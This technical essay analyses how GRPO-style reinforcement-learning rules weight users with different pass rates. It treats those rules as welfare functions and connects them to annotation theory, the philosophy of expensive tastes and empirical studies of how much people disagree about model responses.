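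A pass rate near 0 or 1 is hard to move. The same contrast changes a pass rate of 0.1 or 0.9 only 36% as much as it changes one of 0.5. GRPO's push is only 40% weaker at those rates than at 0.5, so it still gives more weight to each percentage point gained there. Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng (2025), in *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization*, show that reweighting the contrast is, in general, equivalent to changing the objective.

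Which description matters depends on whether the users compete. Suppose each user's pass rate has its own parameter, so training for one user doesn't affect another. The middling user's pass rate then initially rises 4.6 times as fast as the hard user's under GRPO, and 7.7 times as fast under Dr. GRPO. The hard user improves slowly under both methods, but GRPO's division by the standard deviation helps that user.

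If raising one user's pass rate lowers another's, the weights on the pass rates determine which trades are worthwhile. Under GRPO, a one-point gain for the hard user can offset a loss of up to 1.67 points for the middling user, compared with one point under Dr. GRPO. But both methods give a point for the easy user the same weight as a point for the hard user.

### What each rule maximises

A weight on the pass rate is the slope of an objective. Dr. GRPO's constant weight means that it climbs the average pass rate. GRPO's weight is the slope of a curve, the arcsine transform:

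$$\frac{d}{dp}\,2\arcsin\sqrt{p}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}$$

Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, show that several popular training rules fit this pattern, each performing gradient ascent on a different increasing function of the pass rate $p$. Fine-tuning only on correct answers is approximately gradient ascent on $\log p$. Dividing rewards by their variance instead of their standard deviation is approximately gradient ascent on the log odds of passing.

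*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes training to maximize $\log p$, where $p$ is the pass rate. Its method, MaxRL, divides by the mean reward. *RL2ML* (2026) gives the resulting weight on the pass rate as $1/p$. The table shows the large-sample weights for pass rates of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, in that order.

| Rule | Weight on the contrast | Weight on the pass rate | Objective |
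|---|---|---|---|
| Dr. GRPO | 0.09, 0.25, 0.09 | 1.0, 1.0, 1.0 | $p$ |
| GRPO | 0.30, 0.50, 0.30 | 3.3, 2.0, 3.3 | $2\arcsin\sqrt p$ |
| Division by the variance | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 | 11.1, 4.0, 11.1 | $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$ |
| Division by the mean | 0.10, 0.50, 0.90 | 1.1, 2.0, 10.0 | $\log p$ |

Li and colleagues favour giving every contrast the same weight, which corresponds to the third row. Their change in effect adds a division by the standard deviation, while Dr. GRPO removes one, so the two remedies for "difficulty bias" work in opposite directions.

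If each prompt comes from a different user, these objectives become welfare rules. Dr. GRPO maximises the plain average. Division by the mean maximises the product of the pass rates, which is the Nash rule in the family that Zhong and colleagues use. The arcsine belongs to neither end of that family, nor anywhere between them. The following comparison, which is an addition to the papers above, gives two users the same average pass rate in each pair of rows:

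| Pass rates | Average | Sum of arcsine transforms | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 and 0.2 | 0.20 | **1.85** | **0.04** |
| 0.1 and 0.3 | 0.20 | 1.80 | 0.03 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.50 | 3.14 | **0.25** |
| 0.1 and 0.9 | 0.50 | 3.14 | 0.09 |
| 0.8 and 0.8 | 0.80 | 4.43 | **0.64** |
| 0.7 and 0.9 | 0.80 | **4.48** | 0.63 |

For the same average pass rate, GRPO's objective scores equality higher when both users are badly served and inequality higher when both are well served. It gives two users at 0.5 the same score as a pair at 0.9 and 0.1. Few people would choose such a rule for fairness, and nobody seems to have done so. The arcsine is a standard way to stabilize the variance of proportions, but Davis and Recht say they are not sure why it would be a good choice for training. They see no reason to prefer any of these functions to the plain pass rate.

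They also point out that the choice matters less for a sufficiently flexible policy, because all these objectives are highest when every pass rate is 1. When the system knows who is asking, users compete only because the network, the training budget or the KL penalty limits what it can learn. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that GRPO's extra weight multiplies the reward but not the KL penalty. It is therefore equally easy for the policy to move away from the starting model for users with pass rates of 0.1 and 0.9, and harder for a user with a pass rate of 0.5.

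### P-GRPO's own example

Wang and colleagues illustrate their argument with three groups that have these pass rates. They calculate the average sizes of GRPO's advantages, 0.60, 1.00 and 0.60, and conclude that GRPO suppresses the groups at the extremes. They write that P-GRPO "corrects this imbalance" but don't calculate its advantages.

P-GRPO's advantages turn out to be the same as GRPO's in this example. Every prompt in a group has the same pass rate, so the group's history has a mean of $p$ and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which are the numbers GRPO already uses. The advantages therefore average 0.60, 1.00 and 0.60 in size under both methods, and the example doesn't show the claimed correction. It also doesn't show a bias against users who are hard to satisfy, since the easy and hard groups both average 0.60.

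### When prompts within a group differ

P-GRPO does change the weights when some of a group's prompts are harder than others. Wang and colleagues don't work out this case, so the derivation here is an addition to their paper. Let prompt $x$ have pass rate $p_x$, and let $P$ be the average pass rate over the group's prompts. Treat the group's running mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma_{\text{group}}$ as fixed during a step. Subtracting the constant $\mu$ doesn't affect the expected update, which leaves

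$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{R-\mu}{\sigma_{\text{group}}}\,\nabla\log\pi\right]=\frac{\nabla p_x}{\sigma_{\text{group}}},\qquad \sigma_{\text{group}}=\sqrt{P(1-P)}$$

The table compares the resulting weights on the pass rate with GRPO's.

| Group | Pass rates of its prompts | GRPO's weights | P-GRPO's weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | All 0.1 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| Easy | All 0.9 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| Mixed | Half 0.1, half 0.9 | 3.3 and 3.3 | 2.0 and 2.0 |
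| Hard and uneven | Half 0.02, half 0.18 | 7.1 and 2.6 | 3.3 and 3.3 |

P-GRPO works like GRPO between groups and like Dr. GRPO within a group, where it gives equal weight to equal gains in success rate on any prompt. If the running record kept up with the policy, P-GRPO would follow the gradient of $2\arcsin\sqrt{P}$ for each group, where $P$ is the group's average success rate. GRPO applies the same function to each prompt's success rate. P-GRPO arguably suits fairness between groups better, because a group's contribution to the objective doesn't depend on how its successes are spread over its prompts.

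But rescaling treats very easy and very hard groups alike, and it sometimes gives the easier group more weight. If the averages of 0.8 and 0.3 in Wang and colleagues' opening diagram were pass rates, P-GRPO's weights would be 2.5 for the easy majority and 2.2 for the hard minority. Whenever two groups both pass more than half the time, the one that passes more often gets the larger weight. This probably applied to most groups in the MovieLens test, where overall accuracy was above 70%.

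With a single group, P-GRPO gives every prompt the same weight, so its expected update has the same direction as Dr. GRPO's. Wang and colleagues ran this version, and it achieved part of the full method's accuracy gain over GRPO. That part can't come from treating user groups differently.

Wang and colleagues also describe a case in which a group's spread is much smaller than the spread of the current responses. P-GRPO then amplifies the update, which they call the mechanism that counteracts the suppression of minority groups. However, this can't be the usual situation for any group whose record is up to date. A group's total variance is the average variance within its prompts plus the variance between their pass rates:

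$$P(1-P)=\mathrm{mean}\big[p_x(1-p_x)\big]+\mathrm{var}\big[p_x\big]$$

The average variance within prompts therefore can't exceed the group's variance. Amplification happens for individual prompts, or when the record lags behind a policy that has improved. These derivations ignore the cap on how far each update can move the policy. That seems safe for P-GRPO, because Wang and colleagues report that the cap almost never took effect.

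When rewards aren't limited to 0 and 1, how high a user's rewards are doesn't determine how much they vary, so dividing rewards by their spread helps hard-to-satisfy users only if their rewards also vary less. In the example with short, mixed and technical answers, the hard-to-satisfy user's rewards vary slightly less, so dividing by the spread raises this user's weight by about 20% relative to the easy-to-satisfy user's.

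### When every sample fails

The weights so far assume many samples per prompt, but trainers commonly use eight or sixteen. With eight samples and a pass rate of 0.1, all eight fail 43% of the time. The mean and every reward are then zero, so GRPO gives every response an advantage of zero and the policy learns nothing. Bay and Yearick call this a silent group. (The "group" here is the set of sampled responses, not a group of users.) Its probability is

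$$P(\text{silent})=p^G+(1-p)^G$$

A user at 0.9 loses just as many sets, because all eight responses pass. For a user at 0.5 the figure is under 1%.

Small samples weaken the learning signal even when some responses pass. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) proves that GRPO underestimates the advantage of correct responses to hard prompts. With eight samples and a pass rate of 0.1, the advantage of a correct response averages about 2.1 instead of 3.0. Under Bay and Yearick's exact formula for the average update, the weight on the pass rate is then 2.3 for the hard user and 1.9 for the middling one, instead of 3.3 and 2.0. With $G$ samples, a prompt's weight can't exceed $\sqrt{G-1}$ however hard the prompt is, so the limit with eight samples is 2.6.

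Dr. GRPO has no such distortion. *Prompts Live on an Arc* (2026) reports that its expected update is exactly $(G-1)/G$ times the gradient of the pass rate. A silent set also contributes nothing to its update, but the sets that contain a success make up for this on average.

P-GRPO still trains on silent sets because it subtracts the group's historical mean from each reward. In the hard group, where that mean is 0.1, eight failures each get an advantage of −0.33, and the policy becomes less likely to repeat any of them. The policy learns something about which responses to avoid, but nothing about which would succeed. Silent sets account for only about 5% of the hard group's expected progress. More of P-GRPO's gain over GRPO comes from sets with several successes. If two of eight responses pass, each gets an advantage of 3.0 under P-GRPO but only 1.7 under GRPO.

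P-GRPO therefore keeps the full weight of 3.3 for the hard group, compared with GRPO's 2.3, when the group's prompts are equally hard. This helps both very hard and very easy groups when samples are few, but it adds noise when a group's prompts differ in difficulty. Suppose a prompt with a pass rate of 0.1 belongs to a group that averages 0.5. Eight failures then each get an advantage of −1, although failure on that prompt is normal. Subtracting the prompt's own pass rate instead would give the same expected update with about a third of the mean squared advantage.

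The training system in *DAPO* (2025) keeps GRPO's division but discards silent sets and samples more prompts until the batch is full. A silent set contributes nothing under GRPO anyway, so DAPO gives any one prompt the same weight as GRPO does. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) argues that the resulting batch contains too few very hard and very easy prompts. It instead varies the number of responses sampled for each prompt, so that hard prompts are more likely to produce a success.

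If a trainer keeps sampling the same prompt until it gets both a pass and a failure, the hard user's weight with eight samples rises from 2.3 to 4.1. Larger sets also help, but users with very high or very low pass rates need more responses. Bay and Yearick calculate that GRPO needs 11 responses at a pass rate of 0.5, 36 at 0.1 and 69 at 0.05 to achieve 95% of the large-sample update. If the policy never produces a success, none of these methods can reinforce one.

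Dividing by the mean reward specifically favours hard users. With eight samples, MaxRL gives the easy, middling and hard users weights of 1.1, 2.0 and 5.7. EQPO, the method for medical diagnosis, applies a similar idea to whole groups. Both methods would favour strict raters if the rewards were star ratings.

### Measurements on mathematics problems

Bay and Yearick estimated how much these effects matter using Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 mathematics problems. For each problem, it includes the share of 64 attempts that the language model Llama-3.1-8B got right. They calculated how much of the total update would go to problems at each difficulty level, assuming the contrast is equally large for all problems.

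| Problems | Share under Dr. GRPO | Share under GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Pass rate below 0.1 or above 0.9 | 13.9% | 24.7% |
| Pass rate from 0.4 to 0.6 | 22.8% | 17.5% |

These shares assume very large sets of responses. With 8 responses per problem, 44% of sets would be silent. That share would fall to 32% with 16 responses and 17% with 64. For 11.2% of the problems, the model had always failed or always succeeded, so at those pass rates no number of responses would help. When Bay and Yearick drew sets of 8 from the recorded attempts, 43% were silent, which supports the formula.

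They also ran a controlled simulation with 6,000 artificial prompts, each with one adjustable number that set its pass rate. The starting pass rates followed the Big-Math distribution. After 150 steps with eight samples per prompt, the hardest quarter of prompts had an average pass rate of 0.99 under GRPO and 0.88 under Dr. GRPO. Very easy and very hard prompts received 17.0% of the update under GRPO and 14.3% under Dr. GRPO, a much smaller difference than with very large sets. DAPO, which the simulation represented by resampling silent sets, was fastest but needed 3.5 times as many samples.

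The simulation supports the prediction that division speeds up learning on hard prompts. But GRPO's multiplier, $\sigma$, is always at least twice Dr. GRPO's, $\sigma^2$. Unless the learning rates compensated for this, part of the difference in speed came from GRPO taking larger steps on every prompt. The prompts also shared no parameters, so the simulation can't show which prompts are learned less well when their updates conflict.

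Two experiments with real language models give mixed evidence. Li and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems and compared GRPO with a version that gave every contrast equal weight. With equal weights, the share of problems the model always solved rose faster and the share it never solved fell faster. Equal weighting also enlarges the steps, so the same caution applies.

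*Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) found little difference between rules when training a one-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, which consists of school math problems. After 80 steps, Dr. GRPO reached accuracies of 52.9% and 54.4% in two runs, compared with 52.6% for the standard method. The gap between the methods is about as large as the difference between the two Dr. GRPO runs.

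All of these measurements come from mathematics problems. A model can learn to solve both an easy problem and a hard one without getting worse at either, but it can't fully satisfy two users who want different things from one shared answer. Nobody appears to have measured how the choice of divisor affects real users whose preferences conflict.

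## What a low reward says about how well a user is served

A reward can be low for four reasons: the system may be doing less for the user than it could, it may have no way to please the user more, the user may be content but rate strictly, or the reward model may misjudge what the user likes. Training rules that favour low pass rates treat all four as poor service, but each calls for a different response. When the reward model is wrong, for example, the right response is to train less on its reward.

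### Four users with the same reward

The four invented users below all have an average reward of 0.30. "Satisfaction", which no developer can see, is what an all-knowing observer would record for every user on the same scale.

| User | Reward now | Highest reward within reach | Satisfaction now | Satisfaction at the highest reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neglected | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| Low ceiling | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.32 |
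| Strict | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Misread | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.40 |

The neglected user needs a larger share of the training effort, or a separate policy. Spending the same effort on the user with the low ceiling would gain only 0.02, and other people might lose far more. It would be better to expand what the system can offer, for example by adding silent comedies to the film catalogue. The developer can add 0.55 to each of the strict user's scores, which can change which policy is best under maximin but not under a plain average. The misread user needs a better reward model, because further training on the present one would raise the recorded reward to 0.80 but lower satisfaction to 0.40.

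The wrong correction can do harm. Adding 0.55 to the neglected user's scores, for example, would make a badly served person look content. Most methods apply one correction to everybody. Maximin and EQPO treat a low reward as a sign of neglect, while P-GRPO treats it as normal for the group. Minimax regret does better because it uses the gap between current and best reward, which is only 0.02 for the user with the low ceiling and 0.05 for the strict one. But it doesn't distinguish the neglected user from the misread one, who both have a gap of 0.50, because the same faulty reward model supplies both the current and the best reward.

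New ratings from the users themselves would show whether a user's low reward is due to inaccurate scoring of their preferences. This check should come first, because the other checks are of little use if the scores are wrong.

To find out whether a model is serving a user poorly or the user gives low rewards even to good responses, the developer can show the user better responses, such as an expert's answer or the best of many samples. If the expert's answer earns 0.80, the model's responses can be improved. A failed training run is much weaker evidence that the reward can't go higher, since CurriPO achieved far higher rewards for some users whose rewards had stayed near zero under ordinary training.

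The strict user and the user with the low ceiling are the hardest to tell apart, because both give low scores to everything. Pairwise comparisons don't help, since they don't show how satisfied a user is with either response. Ratings of other people's conversations are more useful, as in Müller and colleagues' study of film recommendations. A strict rater will give those low scores too, but someone whose own needs go unmet has no reason to. The developer could also ask whether the user would rather keep the response or spend ten minutes finding the answer alone. A strict but contented user would keep it, though ten minutes may be worth more to some users than to others.

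### What a rating stands for

These checks assume that a rating measures how well a response served the rater, but many developers collect ratings for other purposes. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles annotators can play, and a low reward means something different in each.

In the extension model, annotators stand in for the system's designers, who don't have time to judge every case. Coyne's main example is InstructGPT, a 2022 language model from OpenAI. Its designers wrote that they were aligning it to their own preferences, and they chose annotators using a soft cut-off of 75% agreement with their own judgements. Under this model, a low reward means that a response falls short of the designers' standard. A low reward that only reflects the annotator's taste is a mistake, and the designers can overrule it. People who are hard to satisfy have no special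 claim, and screening may remove them before their ratings count.

In the evidence model, designers use ratings to learn something they didn't know. Sometimes this is a fact, such as whether a medication dose is correct. A low reward is then evidence that the response is wrong, and its weight depends on how much the annotator knows. An annotator's displeasure is no reason to change a correct dose. In other cases, designers are learning what a community thinks, such as whether it finds quoting a song's lyrics offensive. If 20% of a representative sample give a response a low reward, that percentage is part of the finding, and Coyne argues that developers should pass it on to the reward model rather than reduce it to a majority verdict.

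In the authority model, annotators act as a small legislature. Their ratings count because they are a random or representative sample of the public, and the designers have agreed to respect their decisions. A low reward is a vote against the response, and it counts even if the annotator is mistaken or wasn't harmed by the response. Removing annotators who disagree with the rest would defeat the purpose of the sample. Coyne treats majority rule as a starting point, but thinks fairness may justify giving minority groups extra weight. One of the paper's examples is a training method that gives priority to the groups it serves worst, which its designers defended as equal treatment rather than as a way to get better evidence.

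Coyne recommends using different models for different qualities. The designers' own judgement may be enough for tone, whereas decisions about politically controversial answers call for authority. A single overall score mixes these qualities. InstructGPT's annotators had to check that outputs were helpful, truthful and harmless, but they weren't told whose standard to use. Two annotators could therefore score the same response differently because they were answering different questions. This may partly explain why annotators often disagree, and it can lower a group's rewards even when none of the four causes above applies.

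A user rating a reply in their own conversation doesn't fit neatly into any of these roles. The closest is providing evidence about a population's preferences, where the population is that one user. A low reward is most informative about how well the user is served when the rating is interpreted this way.

### The dispute over expensive tastes

Even if someone really is badly off, it doesn't follow that other people should give something up to help. Political philosophers have argued about this in discussing expensive tastes. A taste is expensive if its owner needs more resources than other people to reach the same welfare, meaning enjoyment or satisfied preferences.

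The philosopher Ronald Dworkin (1981) argued in *What Is Equality?* that a just society should not try to make people equal in welfare. One of his objections is that people differ in how much they value enjoyment. Two scholars may both value creative work, but one may be willing to give up more social pleasure for it. Making them equal in enjoyment would leave them unequal in things they may value more.

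Dworkin's best-known objection to equalising welfare concerns Louis, who has trained himself to need ancient claret and plovers' eggs to reach an ordinary level of welfare. To make him as well off as people with modest tastes, society would have to give him more money than them, at their expense. Dworkin thinks Louis would then have more than his fair share, and that we can't define a fair share by how satisfied people are. Pomona College's *Freedom, Markets, and Well-Being* (2023), a set of lecture notes, explains that if society gave people whatever would satisfy them equally, each person's share would depend only on what that person wanted, and nobody else's interests would count.

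Dworkin proposes equality of resources instead, which holds when nobody would prefer another person's share to their own. He treats tastes and ambitions as part of the person, who must bear their cost, but physical and mental powers as part of the person's circumstances, so society should compensate people whose powers are poor. Unlike other tastes, cravings that people wish they didn't have count as handicaps in his view.

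Cohen (1989), in *On the Currency of Egalitarian Justice*, agrees that society shouldn't pay for Louis's claret, but his reason is that Louis chose to develop the taste. He contrasts Louis with Paul, who loves photography but can't afford it, while Fred loves fishing, which is cheap. By Dworkin's test Paul has no complaint, because he could go fishing as easily as Fred. But Paul hates fishing and couldn't have helped hating it. Cohen would subsidise the photography, because bad luck has made Paul's life less pleasant than Fred's.

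Cohen would draw the line between responsibility and bad luck, rather than between tastes and powers. He argues that the line between tastes and powers appeals to people only because it seems to separate what we choose from what we don't, when we don't choose all our tastes and do develop some of our powers. On his view, someone who recklessly neglects their abilities has no better claim to help than someone who wantonly acquires a taste for claret.

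Cohen also thinks the exception for unwanted cravings uses the wrong test. Someone who loves rare music may regret the cost without wanting to lose the taste. Suppose he acquired the taste innocently, and a cheap and pleasant therapy could remove it. Cohen says that if he accepts the therapy, he should get it free, whether he gives up the taste gladly or with regret. For Cohen, whether a person identifies with a taste matters only as a sign of whether he chose it.

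Cohen still rejects equal welfare as the standard. He imagines a man with paralysed legs who can move his arms well but suffers severe pain afterwards. Egalitarians would give him a wheelchair without first asking how happy he was, so welfare can't be the only measure. They would also pay for a medicine that prevented the pain, even though he can already move his arms, so the measure can't be resources alone. Cohen's own standard is "equal access to advantage", where advantage includes both welfare and resources, though he admits he has no systematic account of what counts as advantage.

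People who are easy to satisfy pose a related problem. Jude had very modest desires, then read Hemingway and started wanting to see bullfights. He still needs less money than most people to reach an average level of welfare. Equal opportunity for welfare would keep him poor, because he didn't have to acquire the new taste, while equality of resources would give him a full share. Cohen would pay for Jude's trip to Spain, but thinks Jude could reasonably accept somewhat less than a full share because he gets so much welfare from what he has.

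The obvious difficulty is deciding what people are responsible for. Cohen mentions grumpy people, who need extra resources to become even a little cheerful and who may or may not be to blame for their mood. He treats responsibility as a matter of degree, so a person who chose with less information has more reason to complain. He accepts that this may involve political philosophy deeply in the problem of free will.

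Dworkin later replied that Cohen's position amounts to equality of welfare, because even people who cultivate a taste do so for reasons they didn't choose. Knight (2009) notes that Cohen came to think that some chosen tastes deserve support if they rest on a judgement that their object is worthwhile. That brings him closer to equality of welfare, and it makes Louis's case less clear if Louis sincerely believes that claret is one of the finer things in life.

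### Putting different people on one scale

Anyone who weighs one user's gain against another's needs a common unit, and rewards don't come with one. Two well-known conventions supply it.

The first gives everybody the same range. If $u_i(y)$ is person $i$'s utility from option $y$, the rescaled utility is

$$\tilde u_i(y)=\frac{u_i(y)-\min_{y'}u_i(y')}{\max_{y'}u_i(y')-\min_{y'}u_i(y')}$$

Relative utilitarianism rescales each person's scores so that their worst option gets 0 and their best gets 1, then chooses the option with the highest total. Kenneth Arrow had proved that no method of combining rankings meets a short list of reasonable conditions. In 1999, the economists Amrita Dhillon and Jean-François Mertens weakened his conditions, allowed for preferences over lotteries, and proved that only relative utilitarianism meets the new list. Another appeal of the method is that nobody gains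 influence by having stronger feelings overall or by claiming to. Alamdari and colleagues use the same formula, but only for convenience, because their rankings are the same on any scale.

The other convention gives everybody the same variance:

$$\tilde u_i(y)=\frac{u_i(y)-\mathrm{mean}(u_i)}{\mathrm{std}(u_i)}$$

The mean and standard deviation are taken over all the options. The philosophers Owen Cotton-Barratt, William MacAskill and Toby Ord argued in 2020 that normalizing scores with them is the most plausible way to give everyone an equal say. The standard deviation uses all of a person's scores to measure how far the person is from being indifferent between the options, whereas the range depends only on the best and worst options.

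The two conventions can choose different options. Suppose five people must share one of ten responses, and each response either satisfies a person (1) or doesn't (0). Two specialists accept only response A. The other three people all accept the same five responses, which don't include A. A specialist's scores have a standard deviation of 0.3, so each acceptance counts for 3.3 after rescaling. The other people's scores have a standard deviation of 0.5, so each of their acceptances counts for 2. The table omits the means because subtracting them changes every response's total by the same amount.

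| | Total for A | Total for each of the five |
|---|---|---|
| Equal range | 2.0 | **3.0** |
| Equal variance | **6.7** | 6.0 |

Giving every user's scores equal variance favours the specialists because so few responses satisfy them. It would give the same advantage to people who accept nine responses in ten, because their scores have the same standard deviation as the specialists' scores.

Under equal range, one extreme option can distort how much a user's other preferences count. Suppose the developer adds an eleventh response that a specialist finds as far below the rejected ones as A is above them. The specialist's range doubles, so their preference for A over the other nine counts for half as much. Under equal variance, that preference would lose only about 30% of its weight. But equal variance, unlike equal range, is affected by how many versions of each response the developer lists.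 If the developer adds four paraphrases of A to the original ten, the specialists accept five responses out of fourteen, just like everyone else, so their advantage disappears and A loses.

Applied work often adopts such a convention without much discussion. In *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) asked 26 people to compare possible results of a heart-transplant system on six goals, including years of life gained and survival on the waiting list. An algorithm turned each person's answers into six weights that add up to 1, and the researchers averaged the weights across people. Years of life gained had the largest average weight, 0.37. In simulations, a policy trained on the average weights achieved 95% of the utility possible with perfect hindsight, compared with 66% for the current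 US policy.

Both percentages depend on how the researchers put people on one scale. Each goal is scored from 0 to 1, so weights that add up to 1 give everyone the same range between the worst result on every goal and the best. Zilberstein and colleagues also use weights whose squares add up to 1, and call the two versions equivalent. That is true for one person, because both versions rank the results in the same order, but not when the researchers average across people. If the goals varied independently and by the same amount, the squared version would give everyone equal variance. Someone who cared equally about all six goals would then have 2.4 times as much influence as under the published version, while the influence of someone who cared about only one would stay the same.

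### When a user cares little about everything

P-GRPO makes a choice of this kind when it divides a group's rewards by their standard deviation. This gives each group's rewards equal variance, but it weights each response by how often the policy produces it, so the unit changes as the policy learns. If the specialists' pass rate rose from 0.1 to 0.5, the standard deviation of their rewards would rise from 0.3 to 0.5, and each success would count for 40% less, even though their preferences hadn't changed.

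Because rescaling exaggerates weak preferences, it also hides much of the difference between the neglected user and the one with the low ceiling. Suppose the neglected user scores five sampled responses 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.8, and the other user scores five others 0.28, 0.29, 0.30, 0.31 and 0.32. The best response then has an advantage of 1.9 for the neglected user and 1.4 for the other, so a response 0.02 above the user's average gets nearly three-quarters as much weight as one 0.50 above it.

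Suppose time saved is a fair measure of benefit. Two users would each save a minute with response A, and a third would save an hour with response B. With only two options, scaling each user's rewards to equal range or equal variance gives all three users the same influence. A then wins by two to one, although it saves the group 58 minutes less than B would.

Small differences may also be noise. If a user has no preference but their scores vary randomly by 0.01, dividing by the spread gives that noise as much influence as another user's real needs. The formula can't include a user who is exactly indifferent, because it would divide by zero, so a user goes from no influence to full influence with even the slightest preference. The small constant that GRPO adds to its divisor smooths this jump, but only for spreads about as small as the constant.

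Elections likewise count a ballot in full even if the voter barely cares. This comparison is a reasonable defence of the division if annotators have authority over the system, but a poor one if their ratings are supposed to show how much good a response does, because the division removes that information. A developer who wants to keep that information has to measure the benefit another way, such as by time saved, and test whether the measure means the same thing for different users.

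## How much real users differ in how easily they are satisfied

Most of the experiments described so far used simulated users. Studies of real people are relevant to three separate claims: that people often disagree about which of two answers is better, that reward models predict some people's choices less accurately than others', and that some people remain less satisfied than others even with the best answer a system can give them. Disagreement alone doesn't make anyone hard to satisfy, because two people who want different answers might each be very satisfied with the one they get.

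### An audit of satisfaction with a search engine

In *Auditing Search Engines for Differential Satisfaction Across Demographics*, Mehrotra, Sharma and colleagues (2017) studied whether Microsoft's search engine, Bing, served some age and gender groups worse than others. They examined 32 million views of results pages by 4 million US users over two weeks in 2016. The researchers couldn't ask millions of people for ratings, so they inferred satisfaction from behaviour. They counted clicks, "successful" clicks (where the user stayed on the result for more than 30 seconds) and queries that the user then reworded, which suggests the first attempt failed. Their fourth measure, graded utility, is a model's estimate of satisfaction based on the outcome of a search and the effort it took.

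Men and women scored about the same. Older users scored better than younger ones on all four measures, and the raw differences were large, but the two groups were searching for different things. Navigational queries, which are searches for a particular website and usually easy to answer, were more common among older users (30%) than younger ones (13%). Rare queries, which are harder, were more common among younger users. The measures may also mean different things at different ages, since a slow reader can spend 30 seconds on a useless page and the search engine will record a success.

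To separate these explanations, Mehrotra and colleagues first compared searches that were as nearly identical as possible:

1. They kept only navigational queries, because their purpose is rarely ambiguous.
2. They dropped any query with fewer than ten page views from any group.
3. For each query, they found the result that most often ended the search with a successful click, and dropped every search that ended differently.
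4. They kept only searches that had shown users the same first eight results.

This left 1.2 million page views from 617,000 users, and the age groups now differed much less. But the third step keeps only searches that succeeded, so the matched data would not show whether Bing more often left younger users with nothing useful. The step also removes anyone who meant something unusual by a query, and these people may be among the hardest to satisfy.

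The second method keeps the failed searches. It fits a statistical model to a random sample of 1.4 million page views:

$$\mathbb{E}[Y]=f^{-1}\big(\alpha_{agt}+\beta_{agt}X\big)$$

Here $Y$ is one of the four measures, $X$ is the difficulty of the query, and $f$ is a function suited to the type of measure. Each combination of age $a$, gender $g$ and topic $t$ has its own starting level $\alpha$ and slope $\beta$, which describes how the measure changes as queries get harder. At the same topic and difficulty, older users still scored slightly higher, and their lead in successful clicks was larger on hard queries. But this model doesn't control for what each user was looking for.

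For the third method, the researchers took 2.7 billion pairs of page views, each pair for the same query, and judged which user was more satisfied. They did so only when the two users' behaviour differed sharply, for example when one reworded the query and the other didn't. For every pair of age groups, the estimated chance that the older user was more satisfied was close to 50%. A similar analysis of a competing search engine, based only on clicks, also showed a slight advantage for older users. Because two independently built systems showed the same pattern, Mehrotra and colleagues suspect that it reflects unmodelled differences between the age groups rather than better service for older users.

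So most of the apparently large difference in satisfaction came from what people searched for. The audit can't rule out larger differences within each age group, because comparing ages would not reveal a type of user who is equally common at every age.

### People disagree about which answer is better

There is good evidence that people disagree about which language model responses are better. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studied two public datasets in which several people judged the same pair of responses. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs with four annotators each, and HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs with three to five. Annotators disagreed about which response was better on 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, leaving out pairs where nobody had more than a slight preference. On 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs, each response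 had at least one annotator who strongly preferred it.

The researchers then read a sample of the contested pairs and recorded likely causes, sometimes more than one for a pair:

| Likely cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Ambiguous prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Taste in writing | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |
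| Technical level | 10% | 10% |

Length was the most common cause of disagreement. The technical level of answers, often used to illustrate hard-to-satisfy users, came up in only one contested pair in ten. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from personal taste rather than mistakes. But these causes are the researchers' own interpretations, and because the figures describe pairs of responses rather than people, they don't show whether the same annotators are usually in the minority.

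*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), which supplied the example about South Africa's president, links each rating to the person who gave it. Its 1,500 participants, born in 75 countries, talked to 21 language models about subjects they chose. For each opening prompt, a participant saw up to four responses and rated them on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which the system recorded as a score from 1 to 100.

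As with Bing, people's backgrounds had some effect on what they asked about. Older participants, for example, talked more about elections and travel. But people who asked practically the same question, such as whether God exists, still preferred different responses. Even the most popular model in the US sample was a participant's first choice at most 45% of the time when it appeared with three others, compared with the 25% expected by chance. When the researchers let 100 people from one group, such as men, choose a model for everybody, people outside that group tended to be worse off.

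Some of this disagreement is noise. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a second experiment, for which 530 of the participants returned in 2025. Each participant held four sets of conversations with four models, without knowing which was which, then rated the models from 0 to 100 and ranked them. The model a person rated highest was also the one they ranked first only 69% of the time. If people disagree with themselves this often within a few minutes, a sizeable share of the disagreement between people may not reflect stable tastes.

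The experiment also tested how much people gain from a model trained on their own preferences. It compared four models based on Llama, an open family of language models. The first was the standard version, and the second received a written profile of the user. The third was trained on everyone's pooled PRISM feedback, and the fourth was trained on the same feedback with a set of learned numbers for each participant.

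| Model | Favourite after one response | Average rating compared with the standard model |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 22.0% | – |
| Given a written profile | 17.7% | −3.6 |
| Trained on pooled feedback | 28.5% | +4.3 |
| Trained with personal numbers | 31.8% | +5.8 |

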